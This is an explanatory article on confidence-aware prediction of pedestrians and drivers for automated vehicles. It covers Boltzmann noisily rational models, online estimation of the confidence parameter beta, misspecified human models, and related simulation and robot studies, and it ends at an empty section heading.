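# Misspecified human models and confidence-aware prediction of road users

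## How planners predict people as noisy reward maximizers

An automated vehicle's motion prediction software estimates where *road users*, the other people in traffic such as drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, will be over the next few seconds. The planner, which picks the vehicle's own path and speed, uses the estimate to keep clear of them. Engineers call the vehicle that does the predicting and planning the *ego vehicle*. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the task as a function that takes the last few seconds of observations and returns a probability distribution over future states. The output is a distribution because a driver who reaches a junction can do several different things, and the ego vehicle may have to leave room for more than one of them.

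One way to build that function is to assume that people in traffic want to get somewhere, avoid a crash and not brake hard. An engineer can write these aims down as a reward and predict that each person will roughly maximize it. This often works, but when a person does something the reward leaves out, the prediction can be both wrong and very narrow, and the ego vehicle can then drive into space that the person is about to occupy. Confidence-aware prediction methods measure, during the encounter, how well the model fits the person and widen the prediction when it fits badly. The founding paper, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), demonstrated the idea with a small quadcopter flying around a walking person. Others have since applied it to cars.

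### From a person's position to a forecast

The calculation begins with a *state* x, the numbers that describe the road user now, and *dynamics*, a rule that gives the next state after the person takes an action u. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022), a car's state is its two position coordinates, heading and speed, and the driver's actions are a steering rate and an acceleration. Fisac and colleagues used a simpler model for a pedestrian, in which the state is a position on the floor and the action is a velocity, either about one metre per second in some direction or zero.

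The *reward* r(x, u; θ) is a number that scores an action u in a state x. The parameters θ stand for whatever the engineer thinks varies between people or situations, such as a goal location or the weights on features of the motion. For example, *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models lane changes with a reward that is a weighted sum of nine features, which cover speed, acceleration, jerk, the time gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, and collisions.

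A reward scores one step, and an action that looks good for one step can lead somewhere bad. The model therefore compares actions by their *Q-value*, the reward of the action now plus the best total that the person can still collect afterwards. If V(x′; θ) is that best total from the next state x′, then

$$Q(x,u;\theta) = r(x,u;\theta) + \gamma\,V(x';\theta),$$

where γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. When the next state is uncertain, V becomes an average over the possible next states.

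Fisac and colleagues used a simple case in which a pedestrian heads for a known goal g and the reward penalizes the distance she walks. Q is therefore minus the length of this step, minus the straight-line distance that remains after it. If the goal is 10 metres ahead and a step covers one metre, a step straight toward the goal has a value of −10, a step sideways about −11.05, and a step backward −12. Standing still also has a value of −10 because the reward penalizes distance but not time, so the model makes a pause exactly as likely as a step toward the goal. For this reason, the model in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) penalizes standing still. Small choices in the reward have large effects on what the planner predicts, and they are easy to miss.

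The last ingredient turns Q-values into probabilities:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde u;\theta)}}.$$

The *Boltzmann model*, also called the noisily rational model, gives every action some probability and gives better actions exponentially more. The coefficient β sets how much more.

To forecast several steps ahead, the software computes the action probabilities in the current state, uses the dynamics to find where each action leads, and repeats this from each resulting state, adding up the probabilities of all paths to the same place. If θ is unknown, the software keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the candidate values, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed action, and averages the forecasts for those values, weighted by the belief. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the pedestrian ignores the robot,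 whereas Li and colleagues let drivers reason about one another to a limited depth.

### A driver expected to yield

Suppose that the ego vehicle is on a main road and has priority, and that a car is approaching the junction on a side road. The planner models its driver as intending to yield. Every half second the driver brakes, holds speed or accelerates, and under the "intends to yield" reward these actions have Q-values of 0, −1 and −3. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity they stay the same from step to step. The Boltzmann formula then gives these probabilities:

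| β | Brake (Q = 0) | Hold speed (Q = −1) | Accelerate (Q = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 3 in 10 million |

At β = 0 the Q-values have no effect, and each action has probability one third. As β grows toward infinity, the probability of braking approaches 1. In between, the odds of one action against another are e raised to β times the difference in Q, so braking is about 20 times as likely as accelerating when β = 1 and more than 3 million times as likely when β = 5. The driver makes four choices in the next two seconds, and the chance of accelerating at least once is 73 percent at β = 0.1, 13 percent at β = 1, and about one in 800,000 at β = 5. A planner that uses the last figure will in practice assume that no car will come out of the side road.

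Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient and take a low value to mean that the person chooses carelessly or at random. Fisac and colleagues call it the *model confidence* and take a low value to mean that the assumed reward explains the person's motion poorly, whatever the cause. The formula is the same, but under their interpretation the planner estimates β while driving instead of using a constant fixed in advance.

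The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because only the product of β and Q enters the formula. If the engineer had scored the three actions 0, −10 and −30, a β of 0.1 would reproduce the middle row of the table. (Adding a constant to every Q-value changes nothing, because it cancels.) In a simulated driving example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a driver with reward weights of (4, 4) behaves more like a perfect optimizer than one with weights of (1, 1) at the same β of 100, because the gaps between Q-values are larger. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), where the best action has a utility of 1, a coefficient of 100 makes that action nearly certain; in the yielding scene, 5 is enough. Li and colleagues fix β at 1 to make their model identifiable, because doubling every reward weight has the same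 effect as doubling β and driving data cannot distinguish the two. So β values from different studies cannot be compared, and β works as a measure of confidence only if the reward stays fixed while β varies.

The names come from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels and the *temperature* is 1/β. A high temperature therefore means nearly random choice and low confidence. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) follows this convention and calls β the "inverse temperature", but *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) calls β itself the temperature, even though it multiplies Q by β in the exponent, as above.

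### Where the formula comes from

Several fields arrived at the formula by different routes. In mathematical psychology it goes back to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) traces the steps from this axiom to the Boltzmann model used in robotics. The axiom implies that people choose an option with probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability is the exponential of a reward, this becomes the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and applying that rule to movements through space gives the Boltzmann model.

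Economists reached the same expression by assuming that people optimize exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that an optimal decision maker generally has a single best action and takes it every time, which does not match the data. Economists account for this by assuming that the observer sees only part of what the decision maker sees, so a deterministic choice looks random from outside. If the hidden part follows the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones. Under this account, β measures how much of the person's situation the observer is missing and has little to do with human error, which is close to how Fisac and colleagues use it.

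In machine learning, the formula resolves an ambiguity in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of recovering a reward from observed behavior. Many rewards explain the same behavior, and many distributions over routes fit the same data. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the least committed one, among all those that match the average features of the observed routes. Maximizing −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) under that constraint gives log P(ζ) = θ·f + constant, where f is the features of route ζ, so P(ζ) is proportional to e raised to θ·f. The weights θ are the multipliers on the constraint, and no separate β appears because θ absorbs it.

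Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested it on 7,403 held-out trips. The model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's real one, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that picks the fastest route. A version that applies the exponential to each action's Q-value, as Fisac and colleagues later did, reached 77.3 percent. The two versions can give the same route different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two share the first turn, the route-level model gives each a third, while the action-level model gives one half to the route with its own first turn and a quarter to each of the others.

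Cognitive scientists have also used the formula to describe how people understand each other. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze and had them rate which of three marked goals it was heading for. Applying Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann model of the dot's movement predicted their ratings closely. If people infer intentions this way, it is at least reasonable for a machine to try the same method.

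Planners use the model mostly for practical reasons. It needs few parameters, and the same formula can be used to infer what a person wants and predict what she will do next. Because it starts from goals instead of recorded trajectories, it can make predictions at a junction with no recorded data. It also never assigns an action zero probability, so a surprising observation lowers the probability of a hypothesis without ruling it out.

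The Boltzmann model has known flaws even when the reward is right. Its probabilities depend on how the engineer lists the options. Splitting "brake" in the yielding scene into two equally good ways of braking lowers the probability of accelerating from 3.5 to 2.1 percent at β = 1, though nothing about the driver has changed. Bobu and colleagues tested this effect on people. When participants chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, 47.5 percent went left. With two more paths added on the right, the model predicted that 23 percent would go left, but 41 percent did. Only 37 people saw the extra paths, but the gap is wide. According to Wang and colleagues, the field has largely moved to learned predictors, which are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The Boltzmann model still matters there because β can be applied to these predictors too. Nakamura and Bansal divide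 the variance of a neural network's prediction by β, so low confidence spreads the forecast in the same way.

### Noise and misspecification

A planner's *hypothesis space* is the set of goals, rewards and driving styles it considers possible, and a model is *misspecified* when that set does not contain what the person is actually doing. Misspecification is different from noise. A driver who intends to yield but brakes a little late, or holds speed for half a second while checking a mirror, departs from the best action in the scattered way that the Boltzmann formula describes, so a moderate β describes her correctly. A driver who has not seen the ego vehicle, or who means to go first, departs from the yielding model consistently in one direction, and no value of β makes that model correct for him. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs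 the other way. A model that allows only one fixed goal can account for her only by lowering β, which treats her as erratic. A model that allows her goal to change, or allows an errand on the way, explains her behavior better. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that for people who are systematically suboptimal, the Boltzmann model can, in some environments, predict no better than a random guess. Lowering β still helps in such cases because it at least keeps the planner from being confident in a wrong prediction, but the planner still doesn't know what the person is doing.

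Researchers address misspecification in steps. The software first estimates β from each action it observes during the encounter. If the estimate is low, it has to determine whether the person is merely erratic or is doing something outside the hypothesis space. It then widens the forecast, either by spreading probability over more positions or by computing every place the person could reach, and it can set the margin from the errors in past forecasts. To guard against what the wider forecast still leaves out, a worst-case safety monitor can take control from the planner. The whole system then needs testing against people who do not behave as the model predicts. Each step takes time or computation or slows the ego vehicle's progress along its route, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a confident wrong forecast does.

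## How a wrong model of a road user misleads the planner

A forecast from the Boltzmann model depends on a list of goals, the features in the reward, a value of β, a rule for how the person moves, and assumptions about whether she responds to the ego vehicle and how she weighs her options. Any of these can be wrong. The errors affect the ego vehicle in different ways, and some remain whatever the value of β.

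### What the model can get wrong

Suppose the planner's model of a driver ahead includes only two goals, going straight on at a junction and turning right, but she wants a parking space just before the junction. She slows and drifts to the right, which fits a right turn. The planner predicts that she will clear the lane, so the ego vehicle behind her keeps rolling, but she stops in the lane. Fisac and colleagues describe the same problem with a pedestrian who walks toward a place missing from the robot's model. A pedestrian who heads for a point between two modeled goals causes similar trouble.

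The reward can also leave out a feature that affects the person's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who steps around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see. With β fixed, the robot does not allow for the detour and comes dangerously close to her. On a road, the missing feature might be the opening door of a parked car. A cyclist swings out a metre to pass it, but a reward based only on speed and lane position does not account for this move.

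A wrong β can mislead the planner even when the reward is right. If an engineer fits β to calm traffic and gets 5, but the driver in the yielding scene behaves as if β were 1, the ego vehicle enters the junction relying on a forecast that understates her chance of accelerating by a factor of about 100,000. If β is too low, the vehicle wastes time waiting for drivers who would have yielded.

A planner can assume that road users will react to it too little or too much. Fisac and colleagues assume that the pedestrian ignores the robot, which suits a small drone. For cars, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that predicting other drivers first and then staying out of their way makes the vehicle defensive, since its own actions change what those drivers do. A planner that ignores this effect may wait a long time to merge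 into dense traffic, because it predicts that every closed gap will stay closed. A planner that relies on other drivers to react may pull out in front of one who has not looked.

People also deviate systematically from the best action. *Human irrationality* represents each bias as a change to one part of the Q-value calculation. A lower discount factor γ produces a short-sighted driver, who overtakes just before her exit and then has to cut back across to reach it. A higher probability of good outcomes produces an optimist, who enters the junction late because he expects the light not to change. Larger penalties produce a loss-averse driver, who waits to turn left even when a gap is big enough according to the reward, while the ego vehicle behind her may already be moving forward.

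The last error is in the dynamics. Suppose the software labels a person pushing a bicycle across the road as a cyclist and predicts that she will ride along the road. No value of β corrects this, because even β = 0 only spreads probability over the model's actions, which are all a cyclist's. The same limit applies to Fisac and colleagues' model of a walking pedestrian. Its three-second forecast never reaches beyond about three metres, but someone running at three metres per second covers nine.

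### Why more observations do not repair it

Observations can't correct a rough model if none of the planner's hypotheses describes the driver, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between those hypotheses. Suppose there are two hypotheses and neither describes what the driver is doing. The first gives each action she takes a probability of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.20, so every observation multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.5. After ten observations the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, and a planner that began undecided is 98 percent sure of a hypothesis that still predicts badly. After twenty, the odds are over 3,300 to 1.

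The favored hypothesis gave the ten actions a joint probability of about six in a million, and the other gave them about one in ten million. Bayes' rule divides both by their sum, so the result depends only on their ratio, not on how well either hypothesis fits. A correct hypothesis that gave each action a probability of 0.90 would have made the ten actions 59,000 times as probable as the favored one did, but it was not among the candidates. If the driver has only three actions to choose from, even random guessing, at 0.33 per action, fits better than either hypothesis. A planner can therefore detect the problem if it compares its models with random guessing as well as with each other.

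The forecast also narrows as the odds move from even to 58 to 1. The ego vehicle at first leaves room for two maneuvers, one of which may happen to cover what the driver really does, but it ends up leaving room for only one.

*Human irrationality* tested a related failure in simulation. It generated the behavior of people with known biases, inferred the reward from that behavior, and scored the result by the probability that the inference gave to the true reward. Software that treated a biased person as noisily rational could score worse than software that ignored the evidence and kept its prior belief. This can happen when the software becomes confident in a wrong reward. One set of test problems had 64 candidate rewards. Software that learns nothing and treats them as equally likely gives the true one a probability of 1.6 percent, while software that becomes 99.9 percent sure of a wrong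 one gives the true one at most 0.1 percent.

The study also found that software assuming the right kind of bias, with only a rough estimate of its strength, still did better than software assuming noisy rationality. A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In the study's driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so software that models her as short-sighted can infer her preference from the maneuver.

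### Near-duplicate options

The Boltzmann rule's predictions depend on how the options are listed. This is hard to avoid in traffic, where the options are whole paths. There are infinitely many paths, so software usually works with a sample. Suppose the sample has 90 paths that keep the lane and 10 that change it, all equally good. The model then predicts a lane change with probability 0.10. If the sample has 50 of each, the predicted probability is 0.50, even though the driver and the road are the same.

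Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the weight of each path ξ by a measure of how crowded its neighborhood is:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}.$$

Here R is the reward of a path, and s is a similarity score that is high when two paths have nearly the same features and close to zero when they differ. Together, the 90 lane-keeping paths now count about as much as the 10 others, so the prediction returns to roughly one half.

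The flaw also distorts what the software learns from watching people. If many good paths lie near the observed one, they lower its probability and the software learns too little from it. If few paths lie nearby, the software learns too much. To test how much this matters, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then inferred each person's preferences ten times, each time with a different random sample of alternative paths. In two of three tasks, the corrected rule gave more consistent answers from a single demonstration. For the task they report in detail, this advantage held with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths and vanished at 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary Boltzmann rule was more consistent at the smallest sample size. A planner that watches one driver for a few seconds, with little time to compute, is closer to the conditions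 in which the corrected rule helped, a single demonstration and a small sample.

### Whether small errors stay small

No model of a driver will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model does only slight harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for inferring a reward. It measures the model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its modeled probability, averaged over the actions the person really takes. The divergence is zero for a perfect model and grows quickly when people do things to which the model assigns almost no probability.

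The first result is that a small error in the human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong when actions are continuous. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a person who stays within that limit but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ sets whether she prefers low or high numbers. She follows the Boltzmann model exactly, except that when θ is below 0.001 she is a billion times more likely to pick a number from one very narrow window. If the window is narrow enough, she still almost never picks from it, so her behavior barely differs from the model. But if the single observation falls inside the window, a θ near zero explains it best, and inference with the Boltzmann model cannot produce that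 result.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, because her quirk sits exactly where the observer happened to look. They therefore add a condition, called *strong log-concavity*, which the true behavior and the model must both satisfy. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, a choice that has become less attractive may not become more attractive again. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big],$$

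where θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ the inferred one, D_KL the divergence in the states the person visits, and c a constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

The limit can still be very loose. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence with a formula that depends on the two discount factors. With three actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.95 in the model and 0.90 in the person, the formula allows a divergence of up to 60. For comparison, a driver who always accelerates when the model expects her to yield has a divergence of 3.3 at β = 1 and 15 at β = 5. The theorem supports the claim that a better model gives a better reward estimate, but it does not guarantee a good one.

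The experimental results are more reassuring than the formula. In small grid mazes, the simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards, and the error in the inferred reward rose gently with the divergence. Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this real behavior into the software's near-optimal model, the estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. The study did not test driving. Hong and colleagues also decline to bound how well a planner would perform with the inferred reward, because in some environments a small disagreement about rewards causes a large difference in outcome.

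A wrong model of another driver can lead to a collision during a lane change. *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) has an ego vehicle plan with a learned model of the other driver, then searches for the smallest change in that driver that leads to a collision. The learned reward has five features: distance to the road edge, distance to the middle of the lane, heading, speed and distance to other cars. The driver's true reward is assumed to be within δ of the learned reward on every path. Among the paths that are optimal for some reward within that bound, the search picks the one that is worst for the ego vehicle.

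Checking every possible reward would take too long, but it is provably unnecessary. Let R* be the learned reward of the path that the model predicts. A different path is possible exactly when its learned reward is greater than R* − 2δ. The factor of two arises because the true reward can be up to δ higher than the learned reward for the different path and up to δ lower for the predicted path. The search therefore only has to cover near-optimal paths.

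In one simulated scene the cars collided once δ reached 0.11, and in another at 0.025, so the tolerance for error depends heavily on the scene. Because δ is measured in units of reward, it does not indicate how odd the driver's behavior would look to an observer. To find a realistic δ, Sadigh and colleagues propose asking people which of two paths they prefer and estimating the error in the learned reward from their answers. They concede that people's survey preferences can differ from how they drive.

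But a wrong model sometimes produces a better plan, as Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. In their simulation, the ego vehicle drives in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a human driver behind it in the middle or left lane. It does best if it merges left in front of the human, who then makes room. One version of the planner models the human as a reward maximizer who can see the ego vehicle's plan, and the other predicts the human with a neural network. The researchers then replaced the simulated human with eight others who break the reward model's assumptions. For example, one has blind spots, one plans a single step ahead, one panics and stops when a car comes close behind, and one wants to stay in front of the ego vehicle.

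The reward model performed well, and the neural network did not outperform it even with extra training data. The reward model benefited from wrongly predicting that the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down. The planner looks only a short way ahead, and with a correct prediction it would not have judged the merge worthwhile. With the wrong prediction it merged, and it collected more reward over the whole drive. The planner's short horizon and the wrong prediction cancelled out here, but Swamy and colleagues warn that in other settings the errors could add up. Their score is the reward that the ego vehicle collects, which penalizes closeness and collisions but also counts progress, so a pushy merge can score well.

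The neural network's failure matters more for real vehicles. The network was first trained on data from a human driving alone, so it predicted that the human would not respond to a merge. The planner therefore let the human pass and merged behind. Collecting more data while driving this way did not help, because the ego vehicle never tried to merge in front and so never recorded anyone making room. The network caught up only when the researchers gave it examples from the best possible policy.

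These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues average over states and find that a better model gives a better estimate of what the person wants. Sadigh and colleagues look for the worst path in a single scene and find that a small error can be enough to cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues measure the ego vehicle's own success and find that it depends on the planner as much as on the prediction. A model error matters when it changes what the ego vehicle does and leaves it little room to recover, and a model's average accuracy does not show when that will happen. All three studies also rely on simulated worlds, and the researchers invented the eight unusual drivers.

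### Prediction errors inside learned driving models

Many newer driving systems have no explicit reward and no separate forecast. A single neural network turns observations into actions, and any prediction of other vehicles is in its internal activations. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such predictions by training simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, on the activations. The probes had to identify which of 64 grid cells, each 12.5 metres wide, a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They probed a network that imitates recorded human drivers, a network trained by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, an existing model that predicts the motion of several vehicles at once.

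With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles but still did not single out the nearby ones that were getting closer. Jeon and colleagues also found that, before simulated collisions, the imitation network's signal for the area around the vehicle stayed weak and diffuse until about one second before impact, whereas a car braking hard from 50 kilometres per hour needs about 1.7 seconds to stop. The network trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that the evidence is thin. When the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should make driving easier, both networks left the road more often. The networks had apparently learned to use other cars as a cue for where to drive.

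In these observations, a late prediction and a crash occur together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. To test for causation, Jeon and colleagues changed the prediction inside the network and observed how the plan changed. They took the direction that a probe associates with a chosen future position and added it to the activations for another vehicle, then used a second probe to read where the plan would take the ego vehicle. In some cases they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the ego vehicle's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

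The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the network trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is good evidence that the networks use their predictions when they plan. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that correcting a prediction prevents crashes, because only 34 of the 181 cases corrected a mistake, and the researchers read the new plans from the activations without driving them. The coarse grid also hides errors of several metres, enough to decide whether two cars touch. In more than a third of the cases for each network, the plan did not change, so a better prediction alone would not have altered the vehicle's plan.

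## Estimating confidence in the model while driving

After every observation, a planner can check what probability its model had assigned to the action the person just took, although it cannot directly see which part of the model is wrong. Fisac and colleagues turned this check into a running estimate of β. They treat β as a *hidden state*, a quantity the software cannot measure directly and that may change from moment to moment.

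Because β measures how well the model fits a person's behavior and is not a trait of the person, a good estimate does not stay accurate for the whole encounter. The same pedestrian has a high β while she walks to a goal on the robot's list and a low one ten seconds later, when she heads somewhere not on the list.

### From observed motion to a belief

Sensors record positions, so the software first has to work out which action produced the motion. Fisac and colleagues do this by inverting the motion model. If a pedestrian moves 0.3 metres east and 0.4 metres north in half a second, she is walking at one metre per second, about 53 degrees north of east. If a car slows from 20 to 18 metres per second in the same time, its acceleration is −4 metres per second squared. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe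 Robot Navigation*, point out that this works only if the dynamics are *differentially flat*, which here means that the observed motion and its rates of change completely determine the action. They add that earlier work did not state this requirement.

Inverting the model also amplifies measurement errors. An error of five centimetres at each end of a half-second step can change the inferred walking speed by up to 0.2 metres per second. Between consecutive frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, like the one Lu and colleagues used, the same errors can change it by up to 3 metres per second, about twice a normal walking speed. The filter would then lose confidence in the model even if the pedestrian walked as predicted.

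Once the software has the action, it updates its belief b over the possible values of β by Bayes' rule:

$$b^{+}_{t}(\beta)=\frac{P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta,\theta)\;b^{-}_{t}(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta',\theta)\;b^{-}_{t}(\beta')}.$$

Here b⁻ is the belief before the action and b⁺ is the belief after it. The probability P comes from the Boltzmann model, so the update raises or lowers the belief in each value of β according to how well that value predicted the action.

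In principle β can be any number from zero upward, but the update has to run many times a second, so in practice it considers only a few values. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values on a logarithmic scale were enough to clearly improve on a constant β. If the ten values ran from 0.05 to 10, each would be 1.8 times the one before. This spacing puts the values closer together when β is small, which is useful because going from 0.5 to 1 changes the forecast a great deal and going from 9.5 to 10 hardly changes it.

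### The yielding driver again

The planner's model predicts that the driver on the side road will yield, and β is initially equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5. She brakes, then holds her speed, then accelerates. This sequence has a probability of 0.38 × 0.34 × 0.28, or 0.036, at β = 0.1, compared with 0.0064 at β = 1 and about two in a billion at β = 5. Dividing each by their sum gives updated probabilities of 0.85 for β = 0.1, 0.15 for β = 1 and almost zero for β = 5. Within a second and a half, the belief has shifted from uniform to strongly favoring low confidence in the yielding model.

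This calculation is flawed because it ignores the order of the actions. The belief is exactly the same for a driver who accelerates, holds and then brakes, although she is now giving way and the other driver is pulling out.

The update also gives old observations as much weight as new ones. If the driver brakes steadily for ten seconds, which is 20 observations, and then changes her mind, she has to accelerate seven times in a row, over three and a half seconds, before β = 0.1 becomes more probable than β = 1. Confidence also recovers slowly. After the sequence brake, hold, accelerate, the belief in β = 5 is about 5 in 100 million, and the driver would have to brake 44 times in a row, for 22 seconds, to bring it back above one half.

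In a computer, the belief can reach exactly zero. Eight accelerations in a row reduce the belief in β = 5 to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for standard single-precision arithmetic to store, so the computer rounds it to zero. Because Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying it, no later observation can raise it above zero, and the planner can never regain full confidence in that driver. Lu and colleagues store the logarithm of each belief, which prevents the rounding but doesn't make the belief recover any sooner.

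Fisac and colleagues solve both problems with a smoothing step between observations, which lets the belief slowly even out. Nakamura and Bansal write such a step as

$$b^{-}_{t+1}(\beta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,b^{+}_{t}(\beta)+\varepsilon\,b_{0}(\beta),$$

where b₀ is the initial belief and ε the *forgetting rate*. It amounts to assuming that at each step there is a small chance that the model's fit has changed and the estimate has to start again. The table follows the driver with no smoothing and with ε = 0.1.

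| After she... | β = 0.1, 1, 5 without smoothing | β = 0.1, 1, 5 with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| brakes | 0.18, 0.34, 0.48 | 0.20, 0.34, 0.46 |
| holds speed | 0.41, 0.57, 0.02 | 0.42, 0.53, 0.05 |
| accelerates | 0.85, 0.15, 0.00 | 0.81, 0.16, 0.03 |

The final beliefs look similar, but the smoothed filter responds much faster to later actions. The belief in each value of β cannot fall below 0.033, so five braking observations now bring the belief in β = 5 back above one half, compared with 44 before. After the ten seconds of steady braking, a single acceleration puts about 75 percent of the belief on β = 0.1. The order of the actions now matters too, and the driver who accelerates, holds and then brakes gets beliefs of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10.

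Fisac and colleagues compared their filter with two fixed values of β, 0.05 and 10. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed each one past a simulated quadcopter that was flying to a goal. When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance with the filter. With either fixed value, it came closer to people and took longer to reach its goal. In the last test, people visited two goals that the robot knew and then returned to their starting point, which was not one of the known goals. The quadcopter kept similar distances in all three versions, but it reached its goal several seconds sooner with the filter.

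These results show that adapting β beats two extreme settings. The study did not include a moderate constant such as β = 1, which would have been harder to beat. The recorded people also could not react to the quadcopter, so the test leaves out how the people and the quadcopter affect each other.

### Estimating the intention as well

If the planner has several candidate intentions, it can work out which of them fits at the same time as β, by updating one belief over β and θ together:

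$$b_{t+1}(\beta,\theta)\;\propto\;P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta,\theta)\;b_t(\beta,\theta).$$

Suppose the planner has a second hypothesis about the driver on the side road, "intends to go first", with the Q-values reversed, so that accelerating scores 0, holding speed −1 and braking −3. The driver holds her speed once and then accelerates twice. A filter on β alone, with the yielding reward, puts 99 percent of its belief on β = 0.1, so the planner's forecast of what she will do is vague. The joint filter, which covers both β and the two hypotheses, starts with six equally likely combinations and ends with 87 percent on "intends to go first", most of it at β = 1. The planner can now predict that she will probably pull out. If neither hypothesis had fitted, the belief would have moved to low values of β under both, and the forecast would have become vague again.

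The joint update has to track every combination of θ and β. Three driver types and ten values of β make 30 combinations, which is easy to handle. Fisac and colleagues recommend the joint update for cases like this one, where θ takes a few distinct values, such as a list of destinations or a driver who is distracted, cautious or aggressive. A reward with nine weights, like the lane-change reward of Li and colleagues, is much harder to handle, because ten candidate values for each weight make a billion combinations before β is included.

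For such models, Fisac and colleagues propose an update that takes less computation. The software keeps one running estimate of θ, for example from a maximum-likelihood fit or from light retraining of a neural network, and applies Bayes' rule to β alone as if that estimate were correct. Their quadcopter does this with the pedestrian's walking speed, which it estimates by averaging recent measurements. When even a running estimate takes too much computation, the planner can keep θ fixed and re-estimate it only when confidence falls.

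The shortcut works best when the evidence points to one value of θ. A single estimate cannot represent a driver who is equally likely to yield or go first, so it may jump between the two, and each jump can look like a failure of the model. The software should also score each action with the θ it estimated before observing that action, because fitting θ to an action and then judging the fit on the same action makes the estimate of β too high.

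Lu and colleagues showed that the joint approach can run in real time for several people at once. They simulate 8,192 copies of each person on a graphics processor, and each copy draws its own goal and β from the joint belief, so β can be high for one goal and low for another. With five values of β, ten goals and 96 possible actions, a ten-step forecast for one person took eight milliseconds. They describe this as 300 times faster than plain Python on a CPU. It is about 29 times faster than compiled code on the same CPU, which took 229 milliseconds.

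Lu and colleagues also tried the method with a wheeled robot moving among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. Whenever a person left a goal, the software reset the belief about her to uniform, which forgets more drastically than smoothing does. The robot had some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatch between the model and the people. People also often changed their path because of the robot, which the model does not represent. The trials show that the method is fast enough, but they do not measure how much safety the estimate of β adds, because they did not include a robot with a constant β.

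### Confidence in a neural network's forecast

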